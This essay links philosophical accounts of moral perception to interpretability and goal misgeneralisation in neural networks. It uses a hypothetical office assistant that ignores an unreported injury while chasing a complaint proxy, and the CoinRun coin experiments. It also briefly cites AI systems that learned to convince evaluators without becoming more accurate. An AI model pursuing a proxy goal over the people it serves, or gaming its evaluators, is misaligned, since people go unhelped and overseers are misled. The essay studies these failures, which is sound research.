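# Moral perception and salience as learned representations in neural networks

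## The question and the terms it needs

Moral perception is recognizing which features of a particular situation bear on how one should act. Iris Murdoch, John McDowell and Lawrence Blum all held that much of virtue lies in seeing these features. Neural networks, the programs behind most current AI systems, also respond to some features of their input and ignore others, and they learn which from examples rather than from a programmer's list. So one can ask whether a network could learn to see in the philosophers' sense, and whether a network that goes wrong in unfamiliar conditions has failed to see something or has gone wrong in some other way.

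Suppose an office assistant program reads a company's messages and incident logs and can call a first-aider or alert a manager. Its developers train it by reward, scoring what it does and adjusting it towards whatever scores well. They reward it for helping people who are hurt, and they always score it correctly. But in the training records, everyone who was hurt also filed a complaint. Later, when the program is in use, someone burns a hand and keeps quiet about it. A colleague's message in the program's input asks whether the hand is any better, but no complaint arrives, and the program does nothing.

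This failure has several possible explanations. The program may have no internal representation of a person being hurt. Training never forced it to develop one, since answering complaints would have reached every hurt person in the records. Or it may have such a representation, which became active when the colleague's message came in but had too little influence on the program's actions, compared with a complaint, to change them. Or the program may have represented the injury well enough but pursued another goal, such as an empty complaints queue, which an injury without a complaint doesn't affect.

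Separating the three diagnoses helps discussion, but all three could be partly right about a real network. Its representation of hurt could cover falls but miss burns, and be only weakly connected to action, in a system that mostly works to empty the queue. The diagnoses are still worth distinguishing because each predicts something different about what we would find inside the program.

### Inside a network

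A network turns its input into numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the ones before. These new numbers are the network's activations. They change with the input, unlike the network's weights, which stay fixed once training ends. The activations at one layer form a list, and we can treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension for each entry.

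Single entries, or "neurons", tend to respond to several kinds of feature, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research into how trained networks do what they do. Much current work therefore looks for directions, which are vectors in the space of activations along which some feature varies. The further an activation lies along the direction, the more strongly the feature is present. A good deal of evidence suggests that networks encode some concepts this way, but at least some models don't encode all concepts this way.

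Machine learning researchers often call any internal state a representation, which makes it trivial to ask whether a direction, or any other pattern of activity, represents something. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) draws a stricter notion from the philosophy of cognitive science, with three criteria. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. Harding motivates the last criterion with the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". Suppose a language model classifies it as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the model took the noun "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation makes sense only if some state of the model can stand for "noun" or "verb", and can stand for the wrong one.

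A weaker definition works better for comparing the three diagnoses: a representation is a pattern of activity inside a network that carries information about some feature of its input. This keeps Harding's first criterion and leaves use as a separate question. If use were part of the definition, a pattern that tracked injuries perfectly but influenced nothing would not count as a representation of hurt, and the definition would erase the difference between a network that never learned to represent hurt and one that learned to, but to no effect. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also makes the stricter demand, tying a pattern's status as a representation to whether the wider system exploits its information to produce robust behaviour. Under the weaker definition, "the network represents hurt" does not imply that hurt plays any part in what the network does.

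### Probes, ablation, steering and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations to test whether one can read a feature off them. The researcher collects inputs, labels each one "hurt" or "not hurt", records the activations, trains the classifier to predict the labels and checks it on inputs it has not met. Harding gives the underlying quantity as the mutual information between the label Z and the activations h:

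I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label before the activations are known, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. A probe's cross-entropy loss is an upper bound on H(Z | h), so a successful probe shows that the activations carry at least a certain amount of information about the label. An unsuccessful probe doesn't show that the information is absent, because a better probe might find it.

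Sharkey and colleagues stress that a probe detects correlation, and that it can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the network's output. A probe's success also depends heavily on the examples. In the office case, a researcher who trained a "hurt" probe on the original records could get an excellent score from one that had learned to detect complaints, because hurt and complaints occurred together in those records. The probe would then repeat a mistake the program itself may have made. To tell which of the two the probe detects, the researcher needs examples of people who are hurt but silent and of people who complain but are not hurt.

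Ablation tests whether a network uses the information it carries. The researcher removes a component or a direction from the running network and checks whether its behaviour changes. If removing only the information about hurt makes the network worse at helping, the network was relying on it. Removing only that information is hard, as Harding points out, because the same activations carry information about many properties at once. If injuries and complaints always appeared together in training, their directions might well overlap, and removing one could damage the other.

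In steering, the researcher adds a direction to the activations to change what the network does. If adding the "hurt" direction leads the program to help the silent colleague, then some route from that direction to action exists, even if it was weak before. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, the effects of steering depend on the layer, the strength, the kind of prompt and the architecture, and a vector that improves one behaviour may also activate a correlated feature elsewhere. Help that follows steering is therefore some evidence about the hurt direction, but it is weaker than it looks.

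All of this assumes that the researcher already knows which feature to look for. A sparse autoencoder can be used without that knowledge. It is a second network that approximates the first one's activations as a sum of a few features from a very large learned set. Researchers then inspect which inputs activate each feature. The set can contain more features than the activations have dimensions, which matters if, as many in the field suppose, networks represent more features than they have dimensions, which they can do because only a few are active at a time.

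The approximation loses a lot. Sharkey and colleagues, discussing the method's limits, cite a test in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of a sparse autoencoder that had 16 million features. The model's performance fell to that of a model trained with about 10% of the computing power. They also describe autoencoders trained on general text that lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while autoencoders trained on chat data had one. So a missing "hurt" feature would be poor evidence that the network has no representation of hurt. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) notes that methods that use labels often do better when labels are available. Finding a feature that detects a concept also doesn't mean that the feature can be used to steer the model. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that search through sets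 of features, several agents found features that separated the relevant texts almost perfectly, but very few of those features worked reliably for steering.

Each diagnosis should give a roughly distinct pattern of results with these tools. If the program never learned about hurt, good probes on well-chosen cases should keep failing. If it has a representation of hurt with too little influence, a probe should succeed, ablation should change little, and steering might produce the missing help. The remaining possibility, that it registers hurt but pursues something else, is harder to identify. A probe should succeed, and ablation might change a great deal, because signs of injury help to predict complaints. But ablation shows only that behaviour depends on a feature, and none of the four tools directly measures what the behaviour is aimed at.

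### Wrong goal, wrong reward, incompetence

The office program's failure may be a case of what alignment researchers call goal misgeneralisation, in which a system trained on a correct reward stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines this formally. The system earns little of the intended reward R in the new conditions, yet its behaviour looks like the pursuit of some other reward R′. To make "looks like" precise, the paper compares two probabilities for the sequence of states and actions τ that the system produces. The first, p_agt(τ), assumes that an agent optimising some reward produced the sequence, and the second, p_dev(τ), assumes that a device following a fixed policy with no aim did. Goal misgeneralisation requires low reward R together with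 p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average.

They also name two preconditions. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal during training but not afterwards. In the office example, the proxy is the complaint.

A wrongly specified reward is a different fault. If the developers had rewarded the program for closing complaints, the reward itself would have encouraged it to neglect the silent colleague. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a real case, an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) observes that the two faults can also occur together. The office example assumes a correctly specified reward so that the reward can't explain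 the failure.

A program that met an unfamiliar log format and started sending first-aiders to the wrong building would be plainly incompetent, a failure that *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls capability misgeneralisation. Doing nothing can look like incompetence too, but that explanation is less likely if the program still handles complaints promptly and well. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) show the same contrast in *Goal Misgeneralization*. They gave Gopher, a large language model, ten worked examples of evaluating an expression, each with exactly two unknown values that the model had to ask for. When they then gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model asked "What's 6?" before giving the right answer. It could do the arithmetic but had learned to ask at least one question first.

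The two definitions of goal misgeneralisation don't settle whether it involves a failure to see, because both are based on behaviour. Shah and colleagues say that theirs requires no internal representation of a goal and no desire to pursue one. Langosco and colleagues do use perceptual language when they introduce their best-known case, a video-game agent that learned to collect a coin which always lay in the same place. They write that the agent "might not recognize the coin when it is positioned elsewhere", but a behavioural definition cannot support that explanation.

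Shah and colleagues add a condition that the earlier definition lacks. The system must be capable of the intended task in the new conditions, which provisionally means that a little further tuning would get it to do the task well. If the office program has no representation of hurt at all, teaching it to help silent people might take a great deal of training, and its failure would then count as one of capability. So a system that literally never learned the feature could fall outside goal misgeneralisation. Whether it does depends on how much tuning counts as "a little", which Shah and colleagues leave open.

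### Two meanings of salience

Philosophers and machine learning researchers mean different things by salience. A morally relevant feature is morally salient to an agent when it stands out to the agent and so shapes what the agent does. For example, someone who keeps glancing at a colleague's bandaged hand, and then offers to take over the typing, is responding to something morally salient. Toribio (2024) distinguishes two readings of this sensitivity. On the first, the features strike the agent as moral. On the second, they only draw the agent's attention as relevant, and the agent need not perceive them as moral.

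Feature salience is how strongly a feature of the input drives what a network learns and does, whether or not the feature is relevant. It depends partly on the feature's predictivity, or how useful it is for predicting the right output. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes predictivity from availability, which covers whatever else makes a network likely to use the feature, and notes that networks sometimes come to rely on the less predictive of two features. Predictivity and availability are not independent. In the experiments of *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), measured availability rose as the shortcut's correlation with the true label rose. Feature salience has nothing to do with ethics. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that a target object's shape, which had no moral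 significance, tended to drive their maze-running agents' later choices more than its colour did.

A complaint in the office probably has high feature salience, because it always arrives on a form under the same heading, whereas injuries are described in many different ways. It has little moral salience, since the burnt hand is what matters. If the program were retrained until signs of injury affected its behaviour just as strongly, hurt would have high feature salience too. It is disputed whether hurt would then also be morally salient to the program, or whether that requires a kind of agent that the program is not.

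That dispute adds a fourth position to the three diagnoses:

- The network never learned the relevant feature, and so it had no means of seeing what it missed.
- The network did learn the feature and represents it, but other features have so much more influence that this one rarely changes what the network does.
- The network sees the feature and does not care about it, because it pursues something else.
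- Talk of perception is out of place here, because a learned pattern that carries information about a feature does not amount to seeing that the feature matters.

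## Murdoch, McDowell and Blum on seeing what matters

Whether it is appropriate to talk of perception depends a good deal on what the philosophers who favour the term mean by it. Murdoch, McDowell and Blum agree that people often go wrong before they decide anything, because they haven't taken in the situation they face. They disagree about what a person who sees well sees, and about whether someone can see it clearly and still do the wrong thing.

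### Murdoch: M looks again

Iris Murdoch gave her best-known example in "The Idea of Perfection" (1962), one of the three essays in *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970). A mother, M, feels that her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law, D, good-hearted but unpolished, pert and "tiresomely juvenile", and she dislikes D's accent and clothes. But M is a very correct person, and she behaves beautifully to D without letting her opinion show. Murdoch asks us to suppose that D has emigrated or died, so that whatever happens next happens entirely in M's mind.

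In a passage that Ratajczyk (2023) quotes in *Moral Perception as Imaginative Apprehension*, M admits to herself that she is conventional, perhaps snobbish and certainly jealous, and resolves to look again. Her picture of D slowly changes, and D comes to seem refreshingly simple rather than vulgar, and youthful rather than childish. Murdoch supposes that this later picture is the truer one, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch*, she accepted that it need not have been. A mother-in-law could talk herself into a flattering picture in much the same way.

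Murdoch calls what M does attention. She took the word from the French philosopher and mystic Simone Weil, and used it for "a just and loving gaze directed upon an individual reality". For Weil, attending to someone meant emptying oneself and waiting, and the highest form of attention was directed towards God. Murdoch dropped the theology and made attention more of an effort. Attention in her sense is different from collecting facts. Christopher Cordner, whose reading Ratajczyk follows, observes that M registers no new details about D and doesn't search for any. A person can also notice details about people without attending to them. Julius King, a character in one of Murdoch's novels, reads other people's vanity very well and uses what he learns to hurt them.

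The self gets in the way of attention. Gomes (2026), in *Iris Murdoch on God and Good*, explains that in another of the *Sovereignty* essays Murdoch starts from Freud's picture of the mind as an egocentric system of quasi-mechanical energy. She took from it the idea that people see one another through fantasies that suit them, which the "fat relentless ego" keeps in place. This differs from ordinary selfishness, since M gains nothing by thinking badly of D. But the picture of D as a silly, vulgar girl fits M's jealousy, so M doesn't check it against what D is actually like. Murdoch called love "the extremely difficult realization that something other than oneself is real".

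Murdoch considered the change in M moral, even though M's conduct was faultless before it and is no better after it. She argued that M has been active all along, making an effort she could have shirked, and that this effort has made her fairer to D. Murdoch's main opponents, her Oxford contemporaries R. M. Hare and Stuart Hampshire, would not have called the change moral. They located morality in choice and action, so in their view thoughts mattered morally only when they led to a decision. Murdoch also thought that attention prepares for later choices. "I can only choose within the world I can see", she wrote, and she held that people build up this world continuously through what they attend to, so much depends on what they attended to long before they decide.

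The point about later choices explains why attention matters in general, but not why it matters in this example, where D is dead and M has no choices left to make about her. The example works only if M owed D a fair view whether or not anything came of it. Many readers feel that she did. A follower of Hare could still reject that intuition, and nothing in the story would show that he was wrong.

Murdoch also had little to offer on how stereotypes distort perception. M's snobbery is a class prejudice, which she presumably absorbed from the people around her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry argues that such stereotypes shape how people see strangers as well as relatives, mostly without any deliberate act of attention. Murdoch's remedy may still help, since M finds her snobbery when she examines herself. But people are less likely to suspect a prejudice that their whole circle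 shares than a private jealousy.

### McDowell: virtue as a sensitivity

Murdoch influenced John McDowell, who applied her ideas to the narrower question of what it is to have a virtue. McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, begins with kindness. A kind person reliably acts kindly when the situation requires it. A lioness defending her cubs also acts reliably, but from instinct. The kind person acts for the reason that the situation requires it, so she must be aware that it does. McDowell concludes that she has a reliable sensitivity to a certain sort of requirement that situations place on behaviour. He describes this sensitivity as "a sort of perceptual capacity", and because it is reliable, what she learns through it counts as knowledge. She doesn't need the concept of kindness for this, as long as helping strikes her as the thing to do.

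McDowell goes on to argue that this sensitivity, so far only something a kind person must have, is the whole of the virtue. If someone helps only because she also wants a good reputation, her act doesn't manifest kindness. So when a person acts kindly, the requirement she detects must be her entire reason for acting, and her detecting it fully explains what she does. A virtue is the state that explains virtuous actions, so the sensitivity is the virtue. McDowell concedes in a note that this leaves a gap, because two people might have the same reason for acting and only one of them might act on it.

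The sensitivity also covers more than kindness. Suppose an action will upset one person, but what matters morally is another person's right. Someone who responded only to hurt feelings would get this wrong. If real kindness never produces wrong conduct, a kind person must also be able to tell when a right matters more than a feeling, which is an ability that fairness requires. The same argument applies to any pair of virtues, so McDowell infers that there is one complex sensitivity, and that words like "kind" and "fair" mark similarities among the actions it produces.

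McDowell argues that a moral outlook is uncodifiable. On his view, no one could write down what a person with this sensitivity knows as a set of general principles from which she could deduce what to do, given the facts of a case. However subtle the code, cases will turn up in which applying it mechanically strikes even its author as wrong, and not because she has changed her mind.

McDowell argues that moral judgements can be consistent without a principle, and needn't be just a series of reactions that happen to feel alike. He uses Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who learns to add 2, continues correctly up to 1000, and then writes 1004, 1008, convinced that he is doing the same as before. Any run of correct answers is compatible with a later deviation like this. We are still confident that people won't deviate in this way, and according to McDowell our confidence rests on a shared sense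 of what is similar to what, even where there is an explicit rule. If arithmetic can depend on this shared sense and still be rational, so can moral judgement.

This removes a reason for insisting that there must be a code, but it doesn't show that there is none. McDowell's case against a complete code rests mainly on how implausible one should seem "to an unprejudiced eye", and people who favor principles won't accept that they are prejudiced. The dispute continues among those who agree that people perceive moral properties. Tsu (2020), in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, describes how generalists hold that rules are essential to such perception, while particularists deny this. A further question is how anyone could learn a sensitivity that no rule captures.

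Without a ranking of principles, something else has to explain why a virtuous person acts on one concern and not another. McDowell imagines someone who misses a pleasant party to talk to a friend in trouble. Her concern for her friends and her awareness that this one is open to being comforted explain what she does. But they would equally explain the behaviour of someone who went to her friend while thinking that she shouldn't. To explain why this concern came into play, McDowell says that the virtuous person sees her friend's trouble as the salient fact. The facts that stand out to her reflect her conception of how to live, and no one could fully state that conception apart from such cases.

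In McDowell's demanding sense of salience, the fact that is salient to a virtuous person silences the opposing reasons rather than outweighing them. He argues for this from Aristotle's distinction between virtue and continence, or mere self-control. Suppose a brave man weighed the danger to his life against his reasons for standing firm and found the danger lighter. He would presumably still feel some inclination to run, in proportion to the weight he gave the danger, and would have to restrain it. But this also describes a frightened man who controls himself, whom Aristotle wanted to distinguish from the brave man. On McDowell's account, the brave man does not see the risk in this situation as any reason to leave.

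This is less inhuman than it sounds, because the brave man may still care a great deal about staying alive. The size of the risk also affects whether the situation calls for courage, since virtue might not require him to face grave danger for something unimportant. The danger stops being a reason to hold back only when he sees that he has to face it.

The merely self-controlled person therefore does the right thing without quite seeing what the virtuous person sees, because he still feels the pull of considerations that a clear view would have silenced. Someone who gives in to temptation perceives in a sense what the virtuous person perceives, but a desire to do otherwise clouds his appreciation of it. So no one can fully share the virtuous person's view of a situation and act badly in it. This also closes the gap McDowell had conceded, since a distracting desire prevents a person from seeing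 clearly, rather than from acting on what he clearly sees.

Nothing seems able to count against this claim. If someone says that she saw perfectly well what she ought to do and didn't do it, McDowell can always reply that her view must have been clouded. His stated aim is only to show that nobody should dismiss the identification of virtue with knowledge out of hand because people are sometimes weak-willed. Whether clear perception must move a person to act is a large dispute of its own. Bakhurst (2022), in *Categorical Moral Requirements*, agrees with McDowell at least that moral reasons don't depend on what the agent happens to desire.

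### Blum: the passenger, the administrator and the taxi

McDowell mostly describes a person who sees everything that matters. In "Moral Perception and Particularity" (1991), Lawrence Blum works from cases and is more interested in ordinary people who miss things.

John and Joan are sitting on a crowded train, and a woman is standing near them with two full shopping bags. John is aware of her enough to say that a woman is there with bags, but her discomfort hasn't registered with him. For Joan, the discomfort is what stands out. It hasn't occurred to John that anyone needs help, so he isn't refusing to give it, and he may have excellent views about helping people.

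In another case, an administrator, Theresa, has a subordinate, Julio, who asks for changes to his work because of a painful leg condition. She accepts that the company has obligations to him, but she keeps offering him less than he needs and makes him feel that he ought to pull himself together. Unlike John, Theresa knows that there is a problem, because Julio has told her, but she doesn't grasp how much pain he is in or how it affects his working day.

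In the third case, Tim, a white man, is waiting for a taxi near a black woman and her daughter. A taxi drives past them and stops for him, and he gets in, too relieved to notice what has happened. Suppose that once inside, he realises that the driver may have passed the woman over because of her race. Blum thinks this realisation has moral worth in itself, even if Tim can no longer do anything about what happened. Tim resembles M in this respect, although he is correcting his view of an event rather than of a person.

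For Blum, perceiving, judging and acting are separate achievements, and each can fail while the others are in order. He argues against the view that moral thinking begins with judgement, by which he means working out how general principles apply to a particular case. Judgement has to start from some description of the case, so even if John is expert at applying principles, he cannot apply them to the standing woman's discomfort on the train if he never notices it. Theresa has the right principle but applies it to a milder condition than the one Julio has. People can also perceive well and judge badly, for example by seeing the woman's discomfort and wrongly concluding that it is none of their business. They can also perceive and judge correctly and then fail to act.

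Blum also doubts that moral perception is a single capacity. Someone who spots a racial slight at once may be slow to notice that a colleague is in pain. McDowell, who holds that the virtues are a single sensitivity, could say that such a person doesn't fully have either virtue. Blum's framing is more useful for describing actual people, since none of them has every virtue.

### Someone who sees and stays seated

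The disagreements are clearest in a case that none of them quite gives. Another passenger on Blum's train notices the woman's discomfort and thinks that she ought to offer her seat, but stays where she is because she is comfortable.

Blum can easily describe this as correct perception and judgement followed by a failure to act. McDowell can't accept that the passenger saw what a kind person would have seen, because she still treats her own comfort as a reason to stay seated. A kind person in her place wouldn't count it as a reason at all. Murdoch's answer is harder to predict. She thought that we grasp the reality of another person by degrees and never completely, so she could say that the passenger has only partly seen the woman. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Kieran Setiya reads Murdoch as agreeing with McDowell that anyone who fully grasped the facts would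 be motivated to act.

Blum and McDowell disagree mainly about whether to describe what the passenger saw independently of what she did. Blum does, which lets him say where things went wrong. McDowell thinks such a description leaves out what makes the kind person's perception different.

They also disagree about what moral vision is of. McDowell's virtuous person detects requirements on behaviour. For Murdoch, the object of moral vision is above all another individual, and Setiya and other readers of Murdoch have criticised McDowell for tying vision so closely to action. The case of M shows why they object. At the start M resembles McDowell's self-controlled person, since she behaves perfectly but has to keep her contempt for D to herself. Once D is dead, no situation requires any behaviour towards her, but there is still more for M to see in her. Blum is closer to Murdoch here, as Tim's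 late realisation indicates, though Tim sees an injustice done to someone he may know nothing else about.

### Is it really perception?

None of this has much to do with eyesight, and M isn't even in the same place as D when she looks again. Critics have nevertheless asked whether moral perception could be perception in the plain sense, and some philosophers argue that it can. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception*, they hold that sensory experience justifies some moral beliefs without inference. In the standard example, from Gilbert Harman, Jim rounds a corner, sees some youths pour petrol on a cat and set it alight, and immediately judges that what they are doing is wrong. On the literal view, he sees that the act is wrong much as he sees that the animal is a cat. This would explain how people who have never studied ethics know such things, and it would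 make moral knowledge less mysterious by giving it a source we already trust.

The main objection is that Jim sees only a burning cat and adds the judgement that this is wrong. He already believes that cruelty is wrong, and he draws the conclusion too fast to notice the step. Panizza (2019), in *Moral Perception Beyond Supervenience*, collects several versions of this objection. Harman appeals to immediate judgements, David Faraci to principles that connect the visible facts to the moral conclusion, and Pekka Väyrynen to habitual implicit inferences. A passer-by could see the burning clearly and think nothing of it, so whatever he lacks seems to lie outside his perceptual faculties. Toribio adds that if the moral judgement depends on background beliefs, those beliefs need their own justification, which perception can't provide without circularity.

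A defender can reply that beliefs and training change what people perceive, so Jim's moral education has changed how he experiences the scene, not just what he concludes about it. Wright appeals to research on expertise, where refined perception affects how well people perform. This makes it more plausible that learning can change perception, but it doesn't remove the circularity. If Jim's experience includes wrongness only because he already believed that cruelty is wrong, the experience is poor evidence for that belief.

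Two further arguments aim to show that no one could perceive wrongness. According to the causal objection, people perceive only what affects them causally, and moral properties don't cause anything. Justin McBrayer, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains, replies by going through the main views of what moral properties are. If wrongness is like colour, we can perceive it through contact with the features that underlie it, as we do with the brown of a chair. If it is identical with some natural property, contact with it is no harder than contact with any other natural property. If it is neither but depends strictly on natural facts, then seeing those facts puts us in non-accidental contact with it. This last reply assumes that we can perceive a property by seeing the facts it depends on, and a sceptic about moral perception is unlikely to grant that.

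The other argument is that moral properties have no characteristic look. Burning a cat and forging a signature are both wrong but have nothing visible in common. Ratajczyk avoids this difficulty by treating moral perception as the exploration of a particular person or situation, not the recognition of properties. Imagination takes part in this exploration, sometimes immediately and sometimes on reflection. This account suits M's case, because simplicity has no typical look for her to recognise. But the more reflection the account allows, the harder it is to say why M is perceiving D and not just thinking about her.

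A related problem is that someone who reads about slavery in a novel may come to a justified belief that slavery is wrong, having seen only print. Defenders of the literal view answer that they claim only that some moral beliefs come from perception. This is a fair answer, but they then need to find another source for the rest and show that it doesn't explain Jim's belief equally well.

Preston Werner and Jonna Vance (2022) defend a more modest view, which Toribio examines in detail. They hold that perceptual attention tends to go to features that make a moral difference, and that shifts in attention can change moral judgements. If a car drives through a red light and hits a pedestrian, the colour of the light makes a moral difference, although red is not itself a moral property. This account doesn't require anyone to see wrongness, so it is less vulnerable to arguments about causes and looks.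 It also fits the case of Joan, to whom an ordinary fact about a stranger's discomfort stands out.

Part of the evidence comes from experiments by Ana Gantman and Jay Van Bavel (2014), who showed people words at the threshold of awareness and found that people correctly identified moral words more often than non-moral ones. Vance and Werner take this as a sign that attention is tuned to moral matters. Toribio objects that the processes which explain such evidence are mostly cognitive. The objection is strong because moral words have no special shape, so any advantage they have as moral words must come from their meaning. Vance and Werner allow that moral judgements may have shaped attention over time through feedback, but Toribio argues that judgement would then have a continuing part in the explanation, and perception would not explain most of the effect.

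She asks instead what drives attention. She argues that some information comes to mind more readily than other information, and that people differ in how they have organised it. She adapts this from Jessie Munton's account of prejudice, in which a prejudiced person's information is unduly organised around social categories. A virtuous person's information is organised around moral categories. This explains the case of Tim in the taxi better than an account that starts from his vision, since he saw the woman, the child and the passing taxi, and only needed to connect them. The critics also get much of what they wanted, because much of that organisation consists of what a person already thinks.

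Defenders of Murdoch can answer the critics differently depending on how they read her. Scott Clifton holds that moral perception, for Murdoch, is moral only because attending well is a moral achievement, whatever its object. If he is right, arguments that we can't perceive wrongness don't apply to her view. Panizza thinks this gets the order of importance backwards. In her view, we should attend to people because they matter, and valuing attention chiefly as the attender's accomplishment shifts the focus back to the self. She reads Murdoch as also making a claim about reality, so she has to answer those arguments directly.

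Panizza replies that the critics have too thin a view of perception. They assume that everyone perceives the same physical, non-moral facts and that moral differences arise only afterwards, from different principles. She doubts this about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a priest and a Levite pass an injured man and the Samaritan stops. On Hare's model, all three perceived an injured man at the roadside, and the two who walked on had the wrong principle or misapplied the right one. Panizza suggests that these two didn't take the man to be what the Samaritan took him to be. She suggests the same about a newspaper columnist who compared migrants to cockroaches after more than 400 refugees had drowned. She argues that leaving out the migrants' fear and the danger they face makes the picture of them false, not merely incomplete.

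Panizza uses Murdoch to answer a critic who accepts all this as a description of how things seem to people but insists that their thoughts make them seem so. People can't describe facts without concepts, and the concepts they use depend on what they have learned to find important. Some concepts, such as cruelty, describe and evaluate at once. Murdoch held that if one withdraws such a concept "we are not left with the same situation", so there is no neutral set of facts for everyone to perceive first. If all perception draws on concepts in this way, the part learning plays in Jim's seeing cruelty is no reason to deny that he sees it, since learning also plays a part in his seeing a cat.

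This is a good answer to the charge that moral perception depends on background beliefs, provided that the dependence is of the same kind in both cases. The cases differ in at least one way, because two people who disagree about whether the animal is a cat can usually go closer and find out. If M's son still thinks his wife vulgar when M has come to find her refreshingly simple, it is much less clear what either should do next. Panizza accepts that an account of moral perception must let us assess whether a perception is correct, and in her reading of Murdoch the test is reality itself. But M first discovers her own jealousy and snobbery, which give her grounds to distrust her old picture of D but not yet to believe the new one.

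## The view that the network never learned the relevant feature

Murdoch held that people can't describe a situation without concepts. If so, someone who lacks a concept will miss what it picks out, however hard they look. One could explain goal misgeneralisation in the same way, by saying that the agent competently does the wrong thing because it never formed the concept it needed, and so could neither pursue nor neglect the feature that mattered. A concept here is a representation that tracks a feature in every context where it occurs. If a state of the office program becomes active for injuries only when a complaint comes with them, the program doesn't have the concept of an injury.

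As in the office example, training doesn't reward a network for telling a proxy apart from the intended feature if the two always occur together. The parallel with Murdoch is an inference, because the first work to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation studied how agents generalise and didn't discuss moral perception.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. The only reward is 10 points for collecting the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels that all had the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested it on levels where the coin was in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still handled the enemies and obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

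An agent that runs the length of a level will hit some coins by accident, so its raw score is misleading. In a later repetition, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent, included to measure accidental collection, collected it in 55.50%. In one recorded level, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the missed coin visible behind it.

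Langosco and colleagues also found that the agent went wrong much less often when they put the coin somewhere random in just 2% of the training levels, and randomizing more levels reduced the errors further. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training method, spreading the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere.

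All this fits the view that the agent had no concept of a coin until training made one useful. But it fits the rival diagnoses about as well, since the extra levels may have strengthened the influence of a coin representation the agent already had. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers a more refined behavioural test of intention, based on whether an agent changes its behaviour when an outcome is guaranteed. The standard CoinRun agent doesn't change its behaviour when the coin is guaranteed, so by this test it never intended to get the coin. An agent trained with the coin in varied positions stops heading for the end of the level if the coin is right in front of it, so by this test it did intend to get the coin. But the test can't distinguish an agent that doesn't represent the coin from one that represents it but is pursuing something else.

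### What the agent represents

Before anyone moved the coin in CoinRun, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained a network on the ordinary game. In *Understanding RL Vision*, they broke down the activations of the network's third layer into a small number of directions and labelled each direction by looking at the pieces of screen that activated it most. Some responded to buzzsaws, walls or enemies, and one responded strongly to coins. Coins also tended to raise the network's estimate of its chances of finishing the level.

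This direction seems able to misrepresent, which is one of Harding's criteria for a representation. At one point, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background happened to appear next to a wall. The network misidentified it as a coin, and its estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98% for one step.

jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, took this published network and ran it on levels with the coin moved. It ignored the coin just as their own agent did. So at least one agent that misgeneralises does represent coins, or did in the position where it had always met them. The plainest version of the never-learned view, on which the network contains nothing about coins at all, is false of that agent.

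A more careful version of this view is that the network may have learned to detect a coin at the end of a level, but not coins in general. Hilton and colleagues proposed the diversity hypothesis, that interpretable features tend to arise at a given level of abstraction if and only if training is diverse enough at that level. When they trained agents on a fixed set of 100 levels, the features mostly picked out irrelevant bits of background, and the agents completed 62% and 64% of new levels in two runs. Agents trained on 100,000 levels completed over 99%. The ordinary game varies its layouts but never separates the coin from the end of the level, so if the hypothesis is right, a coin detector that ignores its surroundings would be surprising. Consistent with this, the yellow-brown shape mistaken for a coin was next to a wall. Hilton and colleagues consider their hypothesis "highly unproven",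 partly because it relies on two researchers judging by eye how interpretable the features were.

jbkjr and Langosco found some support for the careful version. When they repeated the analysis on levels with randomly placed coins, no direction picked out coins alone. Several directions contained many coins, but mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground, and a coin generally no longer raised the network's estimate of success. They describe these results as "somewhat inconclusive".

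In a comment on their post, Jacob Hilton gave good reasons for this caution. His network had trained on the original version of the game, but the new levels came from a slightly different version, so more than the coin's position had changed. The method also selects directions by their importance to the estimate, so it could miss a coin direction that was still present but mattered less. He pointed out that a moved coin might activate the direction less, or that the later layers might give the direction less weight, and he guessed that both happened. The first would mean that the network partly failed to register the coin, and the second that the direction had too little influence. Neither group trained a probe on coins in varied positions, which would have been the obvious way to find out.

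Even a direction that stayed inactive for moved coins wouldn't prove that the network had failed to detect them. When Hilton and colleagues removed the buzzsaw direction, failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37% of levels to 12.76%. When they left the network unchanged and made the buzzsaws invisible, failures rose to 32.20%. So the network had other ways of detecting buzzsaws, and it may have had other ways of detecting coins.

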